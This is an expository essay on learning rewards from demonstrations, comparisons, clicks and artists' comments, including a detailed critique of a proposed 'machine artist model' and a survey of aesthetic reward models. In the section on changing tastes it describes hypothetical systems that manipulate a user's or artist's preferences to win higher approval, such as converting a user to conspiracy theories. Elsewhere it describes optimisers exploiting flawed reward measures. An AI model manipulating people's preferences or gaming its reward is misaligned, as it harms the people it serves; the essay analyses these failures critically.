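Researchers have used IRL to learn from artists' brush painting. In *Stroke-Based Stylization Learning and Rendering with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues wanted a program that could turn photographs into ink paintings in a particular artist's style. They laid calligraphy paper on a glass panel, mounted a camera underneath, and had six artists each draw a panda.

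From each video frame, they extracted the brush's footprint, the shape it makes against the paper, and modelled it as a circle with a tip. The actions were steering the brush, pressing or lifting it, and rotating the handle. The reward was 0 if the brush was stuck at the edge of the stroke's outline or went back over an area it had covered. Otherwise it was 1 divided by a weighted sum of five quantities. Two described the brush's direction and its distance from the centre line of the stroke. The other three measured how abruptly its direction of movement, its heading and that distance changed.

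Xie and colleagues wrote this formula by hand and inferred only its five weights from each artist's recordings, using Abbeel and Ng's margin method. That method's guarantee assumes the reward is a weighted sum, so it doesn't directly apply here, where the reward is the reciprocal of one. They then trained a simulated brush by RL on the inferred reward.

They judged by eye that the simulated brush imitated the artist better than one trained on an earlier reward with hand-set weights. They also showed 318 people four pairs of pictures made from photographs, with one picture in each pair made by their system and the other by an ink-painting filter in Photoshop, and asked which looked more like oriental ink painting. Their system scored higher. This is evidence that the whole system makes convincing ink paintings, but it is weak evidence about the inferred weights, because the filter differs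 from the system in many other ways and the question was about a tradition, not the style of any of the six artists.

Asking the painters to judge finished strokes would have separated the habits they like from those they can't help. Suppose one painter's hand shakes. The recordings contain many abrupt changes of direction, so IRL will tend to penalise such changes only lightly. But if the same painter, shown a steady and a shaky version of a stroke, prefers the steady one 73 times in 100, the shakiness lowers the stroke's utility for them by about one unit.

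Judgements could also cover qualities that the five features leave out, such as the ragged, broken edge a painter may want from a dry brush. Xie and colleagues' system adds that texture from scanned footprints after it has planned the movement, so no setting of the weights can express a preference for it.

On the other hand, a judge who sees only finished strokes will rate two identical marks the same, even if the brush moved differently to make them. The recordings would be more useful for a robot that has to hold a real brush, or for a historian studying technique.

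### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's judgements and then trains a policy on it. Several groups had tried versions of the idea on small problems before Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to large neural networks. Their system ran three processes at once:

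1. The agent acts, and an ordinary RL algorithm improves its policy using the current reward model.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model so that the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to each clip's total reward, predicts the person's choices.

The model also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people sometimes slip even when the difference is obvious.

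Adversarial IRL has a similar loop, but its discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, while a reward model learns to predict which behaviour a person would prefer. The reward model therefore still has a training signal when the agent becomes as good as the expert, and it can favour behaviour that no expert has shown.

In eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. In most of the seven Atari games tested, agents learned substantially from 5,500 human comparisons, though the Qbert agent never got past the first level. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made in less than an hour. It isn't clear how anyone would have written a reward for backflips by hand.

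Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. When the researchers computed the feedback from the true reward instead of asking people, learning from comparisons also worked much better than learning from scores in the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better in the Atari games.

They also showed why people need to keep judging throughout training. When all the comparisons came from the beginning, the reward model had no information about the situations a better agent would reach. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the same rally went on indefinitely. A reward model for pictures could fail in the same way once a system starts making pictures unlike any the judges have seen.

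Developers later used RLHF to train language models, usually after behavioural cloning on written demonstrations.

### Combining demonstrations with judgements

The usual way to combine demonstrations and comparisons is to start with cloning or IRL, then learn from comparisons. This order fits Jeon and colleagues' finding about which evidence is more useful at each stage, but the learner may forget what the demonstrations taught it. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) presents LEOPARD, a method that uses all the evidence throughout training. It turns demonstrations into comparisons by treating a good demonstration as better than whatever the agent currently does, and a failed one as worse.

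In four simulated tasks, LEOPARD beat the usual sequence of IRL followed by learning from comparisons. It also beat an adversarial method that trains one reward model on both a GAIL-style discriminator loss and a preference loss. These two signals may conflict, according to *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The best mixture of evidence varied by task. It was good demonstrations alone in two tasks, good demonstrations with comparisons in the third, and a mixture that included failed demonstrations in the fourth.

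Metz and colleagues simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments and trained a separate reward model on each kind. Descriptions generally worked best and were robust to noise. But each simulated description was the average true reward of a group of similar situations, which is far more precise than a comment such as "the reds are too strong". Averaging the six reward models matched the best single model in one task and did no better than the typical single model in another.

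Baur and colleagues instead infer one reward from all the evidence together, with a separate likelihood for each kind. Their maps of a small grid world show what each kind contributes:

- Demonstrations settle the reward along the expert's path and leave large areas uncertain.
- Comparisons cover more ground, but can overvalue places that the agent merely passes through often.
- Ratings identify the goal, but reveal little about its surroundings.
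- Stops, in which a supervisor halts the agent, mark what to avoid.

The combination was best or nearly best in four of six environments and clearly beat averaging separate reward models, but demonstrations alone did better in a simulated moon landing. When Baur and colleagues held the total amount of feedback fixed, a single informative kind often beat a mixture in the grid worlds.

They also tested what happens when the model of the person is wrong. A learner using all four kinds of evidence kept at least 90% of its performance when the comparisons, ratings or stops were noisier or less well calibrated than it assumed. It kept only 38% to 50% when it underestimated the noise in the demonstrations, so the judgements didn't make up for a wrong model of the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate found IRL very sensitive to this kind of error.

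In all three studies, programs generated the feedback from a known reward. This makes it possible to check the inferred reward, but it also means that the simulated judgements and demonstrations reflect exactly the same preferences. A real painter's recorded habits and stated opinions may conflict, and these experiments don't show which the learner should then rely on.

Some evidence is part behaviour and part judgement. When a teacher takes the brush from a student's hand to correct a stroke, the new stroke is a demonstration, and the interruption shows that the teacher disapproved of the old one. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses both kinds of evidence when a person corrects a robot. It treats the corrected movement as better than the one it replaced, and uses the timing of the interruption to compare the robot's movements leading up to it.

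### Why a click is not a verdict

Online platforms have far more records of behaviour than of judgement. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes the usual distinction between explicit feedback, such as ratings and answers to questions, and implicit feedback, such as viewing, saving or forwarding something. Implicit feedback takes no effort from the user, but systems typically count it only as evidence that the user likes a picture, because scrolling past one may mean either dislike or inattention. The distinction is becoming less clear because some users now deliberately click or avoid clicking to influence what the platform shows them.

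A click is a choice, so the reward-rational formula applies to it, but the reward inferred from it may be the wrong one. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), clicks and similar signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. Someone may stop at a garish picture every time they see it but never want it on their wall. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites work on things that clicks alone don't show, such as how good people think the recommendations are and how confident they feel about their decisions.

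*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated preferences of 698 news readers with their clicks. For 77% of the readers, the category they clicked most was one they had said they preferred, but the stated preferences missed much of the variety in what they read. The paper also shows how hard it is to know which articles a reader could choose from. Where a recommendation list existed for the day of a click, it included the clicked article only about 11% of the time.

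In *Learning Data-Driven Objectives to Optimize Interactive Systems*, Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2018) applied maximum entropy IRL to this kind of behaviour. They proposed inferring what users want from their interactions with a system such as a search engine, then changing the system so that users can get what they want more easily. They assumed that continued use indicates some satisfaction. But as Li and colleagues note, people stop when they are satisfied or when they are frustrated, and someone who keeps rewording a search has probably not found what they wanted. The method improved the system in simulations, where the users were programs built to maximise a reward. A designer with real users would have to ask at least some of them whether they were satisfied.

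## The machine artist model: an objective that changes with artists' feedback

Most of the methods described so far assume that a person's goal stays the same, but artists often change their minds. A painter may start on a quiet landscape and decide halfway through that the picture needs a storm. *Building Platform Technologies for Symbiotic Creativity in Hong Kong* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a machine artist model, a design for an art-generating system whose objective changes as artists and audiences comment on its work. The proposal first appeared in 2022, is also known as *Pathway to Future Symbiotic Creativity*, and came from a five-year project at Hong Kong Baptist University. The project had HK$52.84 million in public funding, according to a university press release (2022).

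### Why the objective should change

Guo and colleagues rank creative systems in five levels, adapted from a hierarchy by Simon Colton. A generative system produces varied output. An appreciative system can also tell good output from bad, and an artistic system invents its own measure of what is good. A symbiotic system exchanges judgements with people, so each influences the other's taste. An authentic system also remembers these exchanges and learns from them. Guo and colleagues call only the last two "machine artists".

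Guo and colleagues start from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's theory of control through feedback. A thermostat uses feedback to reach a fixed temperature, but Guo and colleagues argue that artists have no fixed goal, because they work from emotions that are imprecise and variable. Artists also can't be expected to help design the algorithm. They see the system's inputs and outputs, and the system has to turn their comments into a new objective.

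Guo and colleagues present this process as a generalisation of IRL. They call IRL the first machine learning framework that could learn a utility function by itself, although control engineers and economists had worked on the same problem earlier. In Guo and colleagues' model, the utility function evolves from aesthetic feedback instead of from observations of a user's behaviour.

An objective can change because the system is learning more about a taste that stays the same, as happens whenever an RLHF system updates its reward model, or because the taste itself is changing. Old feedback is still valid in the first case but may be out of date in the second, so a system that handles one case won't necessarily handle the other.

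### Components and steps

| Part | Symbol | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | P | Compresses a text, picture, piece of music or movement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning |
| Decoder | Q | Generates a new work from an embedding |
| Artist's judgement | J | Supplies comments A on things like colour, layout, melody and rhythm |
| Artist learner | L | Turns the comments into a learned reward R |
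| Similarity functions | S and SC | Measure how alike two works or embeddings are; SC also takes R into account |

An ordinary encoder might place "wave" near "cloud" because they look alike. Guo and colleagues want the artist's feedback to add looser connections, such as between "peace" and "dove", or even "peace" and "circle". The decoder should therefore not have to reproduce its input exactly, as long as its output is related to the input in a way that people can appreciate.

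The system works as follows:

1. Train the encoder and decoder on several media, or start from an existing model.
2. Train a generator, such as a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise.
3. Generate a work from a description.
4. Let the artist comment. The encoder turns the comments into embeddings that steer the next attempt, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.
5. Fit a new reward to the accumulated comments, then return to step 2 or, at much greater cost, to step 1.

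An artist who asks for a darker sky in step 4 gets one in that picture, but only step 5 could make the system favour dark skies in later pictures.

Guo and colleagues summarise the process as choosing the decoder that is most probable given the latest reward:

Q*ₜ₊₁ = argmax p(Rₜ | Qₜ) P(Qₜ)

This equation looks like Bayes' rule, but Qₜ is the current decoder, which is already fixed, so there is nothing to choose. Presumably Qₜ on the right-hand side should be a candidate for the next decoder. The actual optimisation alternates between two phases.

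### Phase 1: training on the utility function

The first phase holds the reward fixed and trains the encoder and decoder to maximise

α S₁(X₁, X₁′, R₁) + β S₂(X₂, X₂′, R₂) + c S_z(Z₁, Z₁′)

X₁ and X₂ are works in two media, such as a picture and a lyric, and X₁′ and X₂′ are the decoder's versions of them. Z₁ and Z₁′ are embeddings. The weights α, β and c add up to 1. (Guo and colleagues call the third weight γ, a letter they also use for something else in phase 2.)

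This whole sum is the utility function. The learned reward R is only one ingredient, and it enters through

S(X, X′, R) = X · X′ + λe^(−R) ‖θ‖

where X · X′ is a dot product, λ is a weight between 0 and 1, and ‖θ‖ measures the overall size of the model's parameters. The utility function can therefore change while the artist's reward stays the same, for example if a designer moves weight from pictures to lyrics.

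Guo and colleagues describe the last term as a regulariser, which normally means a penalty that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. When the artist is satisfied, R is large and the term is small, so the system relies on its own matching. The term should loosen the matching when the artist is dissatisfied, much as an art teacher encourages students to look beyond historical works.

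The printed sign produces the opposite effect. Because the system maximises this quantity, adding ‖θ‖ rewards large parameters, and rewards them most when the artist is dissatisfied. The mistake matters even more if R varies with the output. Take two pictures with a similarity of 0.8 to the input, and let λ be 0.1 and ‖θ‖ be 2:

| Formula | Utility of a picture with R = 0 | Utility of a picture with R = 2 |
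|---|---|---|
| As printed, with a plus sign | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| With a minus sign | 0.60 | 0.77 |

With the objective as printed, the system would favour the picture the artist likes less. Adding a minus sign fixes this and also makes the term act as a regulariser.

A second problem would remain if R is a single fixed number throughout phase 1, as the description suggests, because it would control only the strength of the penalty. If an artist complained about too much red, the system would match everything less closely, but nothing would push it to use less red in particular. To steer the decoder, R has to be a function that scores each new output. The simplest way to use it would be to add R(X′) to the utility, which is roughly what RLHF does.

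The dot product can also be higher for a different picture than for an exact copy. If X lists the brightness of each pixel from 0 to 1, a two-pixel picture (0.2, 0.8) has a dot product of 0.68 with itself and 1 with a plain white picture. Scaling every vector to the same length, as is common with embeddings, fixes this.

### Phase 2: learning the reward

The second phase holds the decoder fixed and looks for the reward that maximises the average of

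log [ p(X′₀) Πₜ Q(X′ₜ₊₁ | X′ₜ, Xₜ, Aₜ) e^(γᵗ R(X′ₜ, Aₜ)) ]

over sequences of the system's outputs. Here X′ₜ is the output in round t, Xₜ is the input, and Aₜ is the artist's comment. Taking the logarithm splits the product into a sum:

log p(X′₀) + Σₜ log Q(X′ₜ₊₁ | X′ₜ, Xₜ, Aₜ) + Σₜ γᵗ R(X′ₜ, Aₜ)

Only the last part of the formula contains the reward. With ten rounds and γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward raises the total by about 6.5, and adding 1,000 raises it by about 6,500. The formula therefore has no maximum, and an algorithm that followed it literally would keep increasing every reward, whatever the artist said.

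Guo and colleagues cite AIRL for this step, but in AIRL, Fu and colleagues write that the probability of a trajectory is *proportional* to almost the same expression. This implies dividing by a normalising constant Z, as in maximum entropy IRL, which adds a −log Z term to the objective. Raising every reward then raises Z as well, and the two effects cancel. In AIRL, the discriminator serves the same purpose as this constant.

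Restoring the constant isn't quite enough, because AIRL has separate sets of examples from an expert and the learner, whereas phase 2 averages over the system's own outputs, including those the artist disliked. If Z sums over all the pictures the system could have made, the reward will tend to be high for whatever the system makes often. One fix is to put the versions the artist accepted in one set and the rejected ones in another. Another fix is to let Z sum over the comments the artist could have made, as in the reward-rational formula. If the options were "less red", "more red" and "leave it", choosing "less red" would be evidence that the artist prefers the picture this comment was likely to produce.

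### Testing the correspondence with IRL

To show how their problem relates to IRL, Guo and colleagues pair the parts as follows:

| IRL | Machine artist model |
|---|---|
| State | The current work |
| Action | The artist's comment or suggested change |
| Dynamics | The decoder, which produces the next version |
| Discount factor γ | The weight given to the artist's opinion |
| Reward function | The learned score for the current work |

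In this arrangement the artist is the agent, the machine is the environment, and the artist steers the decoder with comments. This is a coherent IRL problem, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the utility function doesn't come from observing behaviour, because commenting is behaviour and the learner would infer the reward from it.

Elsewhere Guo and colleagues make the decoder the counterpart of the policy, which would make the machine the agent and the artist its judge. The artist's comment is then a verdict on the picture rather than an action. For example, an artist might find a picture too dark but say "leave it" because they have learned that asking this decoder for more light washes out the colours. A learner that treats the comment as a verdict might take it to mean that the artist likes the picture dark. If the comment is an action, it suggests only that the artist expects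 every available change to make the picture worse. This second reading is more accurate, but it requires the learner to know what the artist expects the decoder to do.

Treating the current work as the state is reasonable as long as the artist's taste is fixed. If the taste changes, the same picture can deserve different scores on different days. The state would then have to include the artist's current standard, which nobody can observe directly.

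An advantage of using the decoder as the dynamics is that the designers know exactly how it works. But phase 1 retrains it. An artist may have learned to say "much less red" because the old decoder responded weakly to comments. If the learner interprets that comment using the new decoder, which responds strongly, it will infer that the artist wanted hardly any red. IRL is sensitive to mistakes about the dynamics, so the learner should interpret each comment using the decoder the artist was working with at the time.

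The pairing for γ is the weakest. A discount factor reflects the expert's patience and normally stays constant, whereas Guo and colleagues' γ controls how much the artist's feedback affects the system, and typically starts large and falls towards the end. Their formula also raises γ to the power t, so late comments would lose weight twice. If γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5 by round 5, the weight in that round is 0.5⁵, or 0.03, compared with 0.59 for a constant γ of 0.9. Yet late comments are made when the work is nearly finished and the artist can best judge how it will turn out.

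The reward in the phase 2 formula depends on the comment as well as the work, so it is difficult to score a new picture before the artist has commented on it. AIRL's guarantee is for state-only rewards and deterministic dynamics. It does not apply here, both because the reward depends on the comment and because Guo and colleagues deliberately added random variation to the decoder to make it more creative.

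Because of these differences, "generalisation of IRL" is too strong a description of the machine artist model. A generalisation should contain ordinary IRL as a special case, as the reward-rational framework nearly does. The machine artist model is closer to RLHF that uses comments instead of comparisons, plus an IRL formula in one step.

The 2022 version contains one clear use of IRL, in a plan for an AI choreographer. The system picks the key moments in a piece of music and a pose for each, then fills in the movement between them and adjusts it to obey the laws of physics. Audience members can add, remove or replace key poses, and the system treats each edited sequence as a demonstration and uses it to update its aesthetic reward. That probably reads too much into an edit, because someone who replaces one ugly pose out of twenty may not think the other nineteen are ideal. It would be safer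 to treat the edit as a comparison, which shows only that the person prefers the new sequence to the old one.

### Is the artist's judgement optimal?

Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the artist's judgement is the optimal strategy for generating content. But a comment is often a guess about what would improve a picture. An artist may ask for warmer light, see the result and regret it. A learner that treats every comment as optimal would still infer that the artist preferred the warmer picture.

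Artists also ask for things just to see what they look like. Suppose an artist asks for a red background, then a blue one, then a green one, and then goes back to red. If any colour was available at each step, a fixed reward can make all the requests optimal only if it scores the three colours equally. The learner would infer that the artist had no preference among the colours, even though the artist was comparing them carefully.

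Allowing for random mistakes would help with the first problem more than the second, since exploration isn't random. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) suggests modelling the person as someone who is learning. It found evidence that inference suffers when the algorithm assumes a person's policy is fixed but the person is improving. Modelling them as learning was enough for good performance in most cases, even with the wrong settings for how they learn. In several test domains, people who were still learning were more informative than people whose behaviour had settled, because changes in their behaviour could distinguish between rewards that settled behaviour couldn't.

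Guo and colleagues infer from the assumption of optimality that the machine's taste can be at most as good as the artist's. They hope that the machine's randomness might take it further, and Guo told the South China Morning Post's *In warm-up for an AI Celine Dion* that "the machine can have its own creativity rather than mimic humans". The two ideas are compatible if we distinguish the machine's taste from the work it produces. Even without a taste of its own, a system that generates thousands of pictures and keeps those that score highest on an artist's reward function may well find one that the artist loves and would never have thought of. If the system did develop better taste than the artist, the artist's feedback couldn't confirm that it was better, and would probably train it away.

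### A taste that changes

The faster a learner discounts old ratings, the sooner it adapts when the artist's taste changes. Suppose an artist rates warm pictures 1 for 50 rounds, then starts rating them 0. A learner that averages all the ratings equally still estimates 0.5 after another 50 rounds. If the learner instead always moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest rating, the estimate falls to 0.35 after ten rounds and close to 0 after 50. But with noisy ratings this estimate never settles, and it is about as unreliable as an average of only 19 ratings.

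*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) relies on the same idea. Its IRL algorithm uses a constant step size so that it can track a reward that occasionally jumps. The algorithm isn't given the timing of the jumps or the rule they follow, although the analysis of how well it tracks them assumes that they follow a particular kind of random process.

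Guo and colleagues' falling γ works against this. Giving the artist's feedback less and less weight makes sense within a single work, because the picture has to be finished at some point. Over a series of works, however, the system gives the least weight to the artist's most recent views, which are the only ones that could reveal a change. One solution would be to let γ fall during each work and reset it at the start of the next.

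Tracking an artist's taste perfectly would still leave the harder problem of what to do when the system itself changes that taste. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies decision processes in which the system's actions can change the person's reward function. In one example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores being shown them at −100, but seeing them makes him a believer, and he then scores it at +100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead and maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will always convert him.

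The same thing could happen to an artist. Suppose a printmaker likes stark woodcuts, but the system makes them badly, so the printmaker scores them 2 each round. The system makes excellent pastels, which the printmaker would score −3 in the first round and 5 in each later round, after getting used to them. Over two rounds, woodcuts total 4 and pastels total 2. Over three, woodcuts total 6 and pastels total 7, so a system trained to maximise total approval over three rounds would switch to pastels, even though they would total −9 by the printmaker's original taste.

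We could write this as a problem with a fixed objective by adding the artist's taste to the state. But as Carroll and colleagues point out, that doesn't settle which taste should do the scoring. They compare eight possible answers and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that it often recommends doing nothing:

- Scoring everything by the person's initial taste can lock that taste in. It can also make the person miserable, as when an assistant pushes a man to fulfil his ambition of becoming a poet and he then hates the life.
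- Scoring everything by the final taste gives the system a free hand to change it.
- Looking only one step ahead rules out long campaigns of persuasion, but it still favours clickbait, which pleases people now and disappoints them later.
- Allowing only influence that every possible version of the person would prefer to inaction is safe, but may leave the system with nothing it is allowed to do.

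The machine artist model, as written, trains its decoder on the latest reward and doesn't plan for the artist's future approval, so it has less incentive than Bob's recommender to change anyone's taste. It could still do so by accident. Carroll and colleagues warn that periodically retraining a reward model doesn't necessarily fix lock-in, since a person whose preferences have already been shaped may express them again. An artist who has spent a year looking at the system's pastels may ask for more pastels, and the next reward learned from that feedback would then favour pastels again.

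For art, though, banning influence would defeat the purpose. Guo and colleagues define a symbiotic system partly by its ability to change how people appreciate art, and many painters are grateful for influences they would once have hated. It is hard to tell a welcome change from an unwelcome one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if we judge a system only by how well it satisfies expressed preferences, we cannot distinguish one that respects people's agency from one that succeeds by shaping what they want.

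Satisfaction scores may therefore rise because the machine has learned the artist's taste or because the artist has got used to the machine. A simple check would be to have the artist rate the same old pictures every few months. If those ratings stay the same while ratings of new work rise, the machine has probably improved. If the ratings of the old pictures shift, the artist has changed, but showing that the system caused the change would require a comparison with similar artists who don't use it.

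### The concert of July 2022

Guo and colleagues say they demonstrated the model's functionality and performance at a gala concert in Hong Kong City Hall on 14 July 2022. According to HKBU's *Delving into a new era of art technology powered by AI* (2022), about 800 people attended. The university's orchestra played *Pearl of the Orient*, a popular song about Hong Kong, with a virtual choir of 320 voices and a computer-generated video. Virtual dancers also performed to Ravel's *Daphnis et Chloé*.

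The South China Morning Post reported that the choir's developers trained it on the voices of the late singer Leslie Cheung and eight others, and blended those voices to create more. The conductor, Johnny Poon, wore a motion-capture suit so that the choir could follow his gestures. A human evaluator listened to the blend and adjusted the proportion of each voice. The evaluator used this aesthetic feedback to tune the choir directly and didn't need a learned reward.

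For the video, existing models turned the lyrics into embeddings, which guided the generation of about 3,000 frames over four minutes. The software estimated the depth of each frame, shifted the viewpoint and started the next frame from the result. Higher notes in the music raised the camera's viewpoint, and faster passages sped up its movement. Guo and colleagues were particularly struck by an image in which the system bent Victoria Harbour into the curved surface of a transparent pearl.

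To save computation, Guo and colleagues used a simplified system that avoided retraining the models where possible. If the artist was still dissatisfied after several rounds of generation, they would consider fine-tuning the models on examples related to the song. The video came mainly from the loop between steps 3 and 4, in which comments change the next attempt but not the objective. They use "utility function" loosely enough to count a change of input as a change of objective, but any user of an image generator can give the same system a new instruction.

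The dancers' movements came from motion capture of professional dancers, rules about how dance fits music, and videos of a newly discovered box jellyfish. According to HKBU, researchers gave the choir more training data to improve its pitch and expressiveness. A reward inferred from an artist's judgements does not change what the system optimises in any of these accounts.

The concert is good evidence that generative models could produce material fit for public performance in 2022, and that a conductor could direct some of it live, but not for the feature that distinguishes the machine artist model from other generators. Testing that feature would require two copies of the system, one that relearns its reward from an artist's comments and one that only receives the comments as instructions. The artist would then judge new work from both without knowing which copy had made it.

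Guo and colleagues call the framework a starting point and list unstable adversarial training, the ambiguity of reward learning and the scarcity of artists' judgements among its unsolved problems. They also doubt that current techniques could keep any of the model's many feedback loops stable, let alone train them all together.

### Later work by the group

The 2023 revision keeps the model but replaces the choreographer that learned from audience edits with a plan for a language model called MotionGPT. It would write dances in Labanotation, a system of symbols for recording movement. Choreographers would read the notation and give feedback, which could be more precise because they can point to the exact symbol that is wrong.

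By 2025, Guo was provost of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), and the project had turned more directly to learned rewards. A brochure from HKUST (2025) describes a database of people's cognitive and physiological responses, which the team uses to train reward models of novelty, curiosity and aesthetic appreciation. The AI systems then learn to make art by RL on those rewards. This is broadly a conventional RLHF design, except that the evidence includes bodily reactions. These reactions are hard to fake and need no effort from the audience, but they are harder to interpret than a comment because a faster pulse can mean delight or alarm.

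HKBU has continued to put virtual performers on stage. In an April 2026 press release, it announced a gala concert in which a virtual dancer would perform in sync with live ones, using technology from the laboratory of Chen Jie, a co-author of the proposal. The project was due to end on 31 October 2026, according to its HKBU page.

Wei Xue, another co-author, helped to build *SongEval* (Yao, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of aesthetic judgements about music. Sixteen musically trained annotators rated 2,399 songs, nearly all computer-generated. Four annotators scored each song from 1 to 5 on coherence, memorability, musicality, clarity of structure and the naturalness of the singer's phrasing. Yao and colleagues say the ratings approximate expert consensus and don't represent personal taste.

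A consensus is easier to learn than one artist's taste, because many people can contribute ratings and their average changes slowly. But a consensus is close to the fixed standard that the machine artist model was meant to replace. *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025) warns that image generators trained towards average taste override requests for unconventional images. Similarly, a model trained on SongEval would give a low naturalness score to a singer gasping for breath between phrases, even if the artist wanted the gasps and they suited the song.

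## How well aesthetic judgement can be learned

The machine artist model needs a function that predicts an artist's judgement of a work before the artist has seen it. The Hong Kong concert didn't test whether a system can learn such a function. Other researchers have trained models on the judgements of artists, volunteers, paid annotators and the public, and measured how well the models predict new judgements. Some predict fairly well but are still bad targets for a generator to optimise.

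### One artist and his own images

The artist Andy Lomas makes images of three-dimensional forms that grow from simulated dividing cells. Twelve numbers control how each form grows. Over several weeks, Lomas scored the forms from 0 to 10 and sorted them into categories such as "brain", "worms" and "mess". *Deep Learning of Individual Aesthetics* (McCormack and Lomas, 2020) used 1,774 of these images to test whether a neural network could learn his taste.

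They took a network that could already recognise objects in photographs, retrained it on 1,421 of the images and tested it on the other 353. It chose the same category as Lomas for 87.0% of the test images. When Lomas re-sorted 100 images without seeing his earlier labels, he chose the same category as before 97% of the time. A second network predicted his scores with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.716 points.

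The task was easier than these figures suggest. All the images came from one system, and 251 of them were empty or nearly empty because little or nothing had grown. Lomas also tended to give higher scores to images that were harder to compress, so even this much cruder measure predicted his scores fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76. The 97% figure is for categories only, so it isn't clear how consistent his scores were.

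The network was more accurate when it was more confident. It was right at least about 97% of the time on the half of the images it was most confident about, and 67.6% of the time on the least confident quarter. An artist could therefore let it sort the clear cases and look only at the doubtful ones.

Growing a form takes a lot of computation, so McCormack and Lomas also tried to predict Lomas's judgement from the twelve numbers alone. Accuracy on categories fell to 68.3%, and the typical error in the scores rose to 1.88 points. This is a much harder problem because small changes in the numbers can produce very different forms.

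### Learning from choices in evolutionary art

In interactive evolutionary art, a program shows the user a set of images, the user picks the best ones, and the program combines and mutates those to make the next set. The user's choices reflect their taste, and a model trained on them could do some of the choosing.

Ekárt, Joó and colleagues (2012), in *Modelling the underlying principles of human aesthetic preference in evolutionary art*, tried this with 137 people over 498 sessions. In each round, the user chose two of 16 greyscale images. After at least 25 rounds, the program calculated which two of four standard aesthetic measures best fitted the choices. It then evolved an image for 16 rounds, using those two measures in place of the user's choices.

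Very few users were really satisfied with the result. One of the program's building blocks, random noise, scored very highly on all four measures. Noise appeared in only 40 of the images people had evolved, but 320 times in the program's images, and it dominated 64.5% of the ones users disliked. Ekárt and colleagues then removed the noise and ran 24 more sessions. This time eight users liked the image at least somewhat, ten were neutral and six disliked it.

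The measures had fitted the users' choices reasonably well. But the users had mostly avoided noise, so their choices gave little evidence that the measures misjudged it. The error appeared as soon as the program was free to search for high scores.

In *Learning aesthetic judgements in evolutionary art systems* (2013), Li, Hu and colleagues trained classifiers on each user's earlier choices, using a wider range of image features. They described the results as promising and found that different features were useful for recognising different patterns.

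### Predicting ratings of paintings

Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration*, tested a weighted sum of features, the kind of function Abbeel and Ng used for driving. Seven people in a laboratory each rated 1,001 paintings on a four-point scale, and 1,359 people online rated about 60 each.

The model used 13 features. A computer calculated nine, such as the contrast in brightness and the size of the largest segment. For the other four, people with experience of art judged how concrete, dynamic, warm and emotionally positive each painting was. A painting's emotional tone is separate from how much someone likes it, since someone may love a painting as bleak as Munch's *The Scream*.

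The model predicted every laboratory participant's ratings significantly better than chance. It did so even when Iigaya and colleagues fitted the weights to other people's ratings, so taste in paintings must be partly shared. The best weights still differed from person to person, and the group's ratings predicted some people's ratings much better than others'.

### Reward models for images

Developers of image generators need a reward model that works for any prompt, so they collect far more judgements than one person could supply. Two early examples, ImageReward and PickScore, date from 2023. According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), ImageReward learned from about 137,000 rankings by expert annotators, who considered each image's match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness. PickScore learned from about 500,000 choices by members of the public, who used a website to pick the image they preferred.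 Its scores follow general visual appeal much more closely than the details of the prompt.

A more recent approach is to have the model write down its criteria before judging. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reads the prompt, lists the criteria that matter for it, weights each criterion and scores both images on each one. To get training examples, they showed Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, which image people had preferred and asked it to write criteria that would explain the choice.

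This table shows how often each model picked the image that people preferred, as a percentage of 1,000 pairs in the MMRB2 benchmark. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Whose judgements it learned from | Number of judgements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | The public | About 500,000 | 57.6 |
| HPSv3 | Annotators screened against professional artists | About 1 million | 60.2 |
| RubricRM (9 billion parameters) | Existing datasets, plus three experts for new pairs | 31,835 | 72.0 |
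| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No special training on these judgements | – | 74.4 |

RubricRM beat HPSv3 with a small fraction of the data, and a general-purpose model beat both. These results probably reflect skill at reading prompts as much as taste. The benchmark tests whether a model can pick the image that better satisfies an instruction, and a model can often do this by detecting a missing object, without judging beauty.

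Accuracy also depends heavily on which pairs the benchmark includes. On another test, GenAI-Bench, RubricRM scored 74.1%. When Kan and colleagues kept only the pairs on which three experts agreed with each other and with the original label, RubricRM's score rose to 84.5%. Some of the discarded pairs had been mislabelled, but others were presumably ones on which reasonable people differ. Removing pairs of the second kind makes the test easier and less informative about taste.

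### Reward models for music

Google's MusicRL (2024) was an early attempt to do the same for music. Google collected 300,000 pairwise preferences from users of a music generator and used them to fine-tune the generator with RL.

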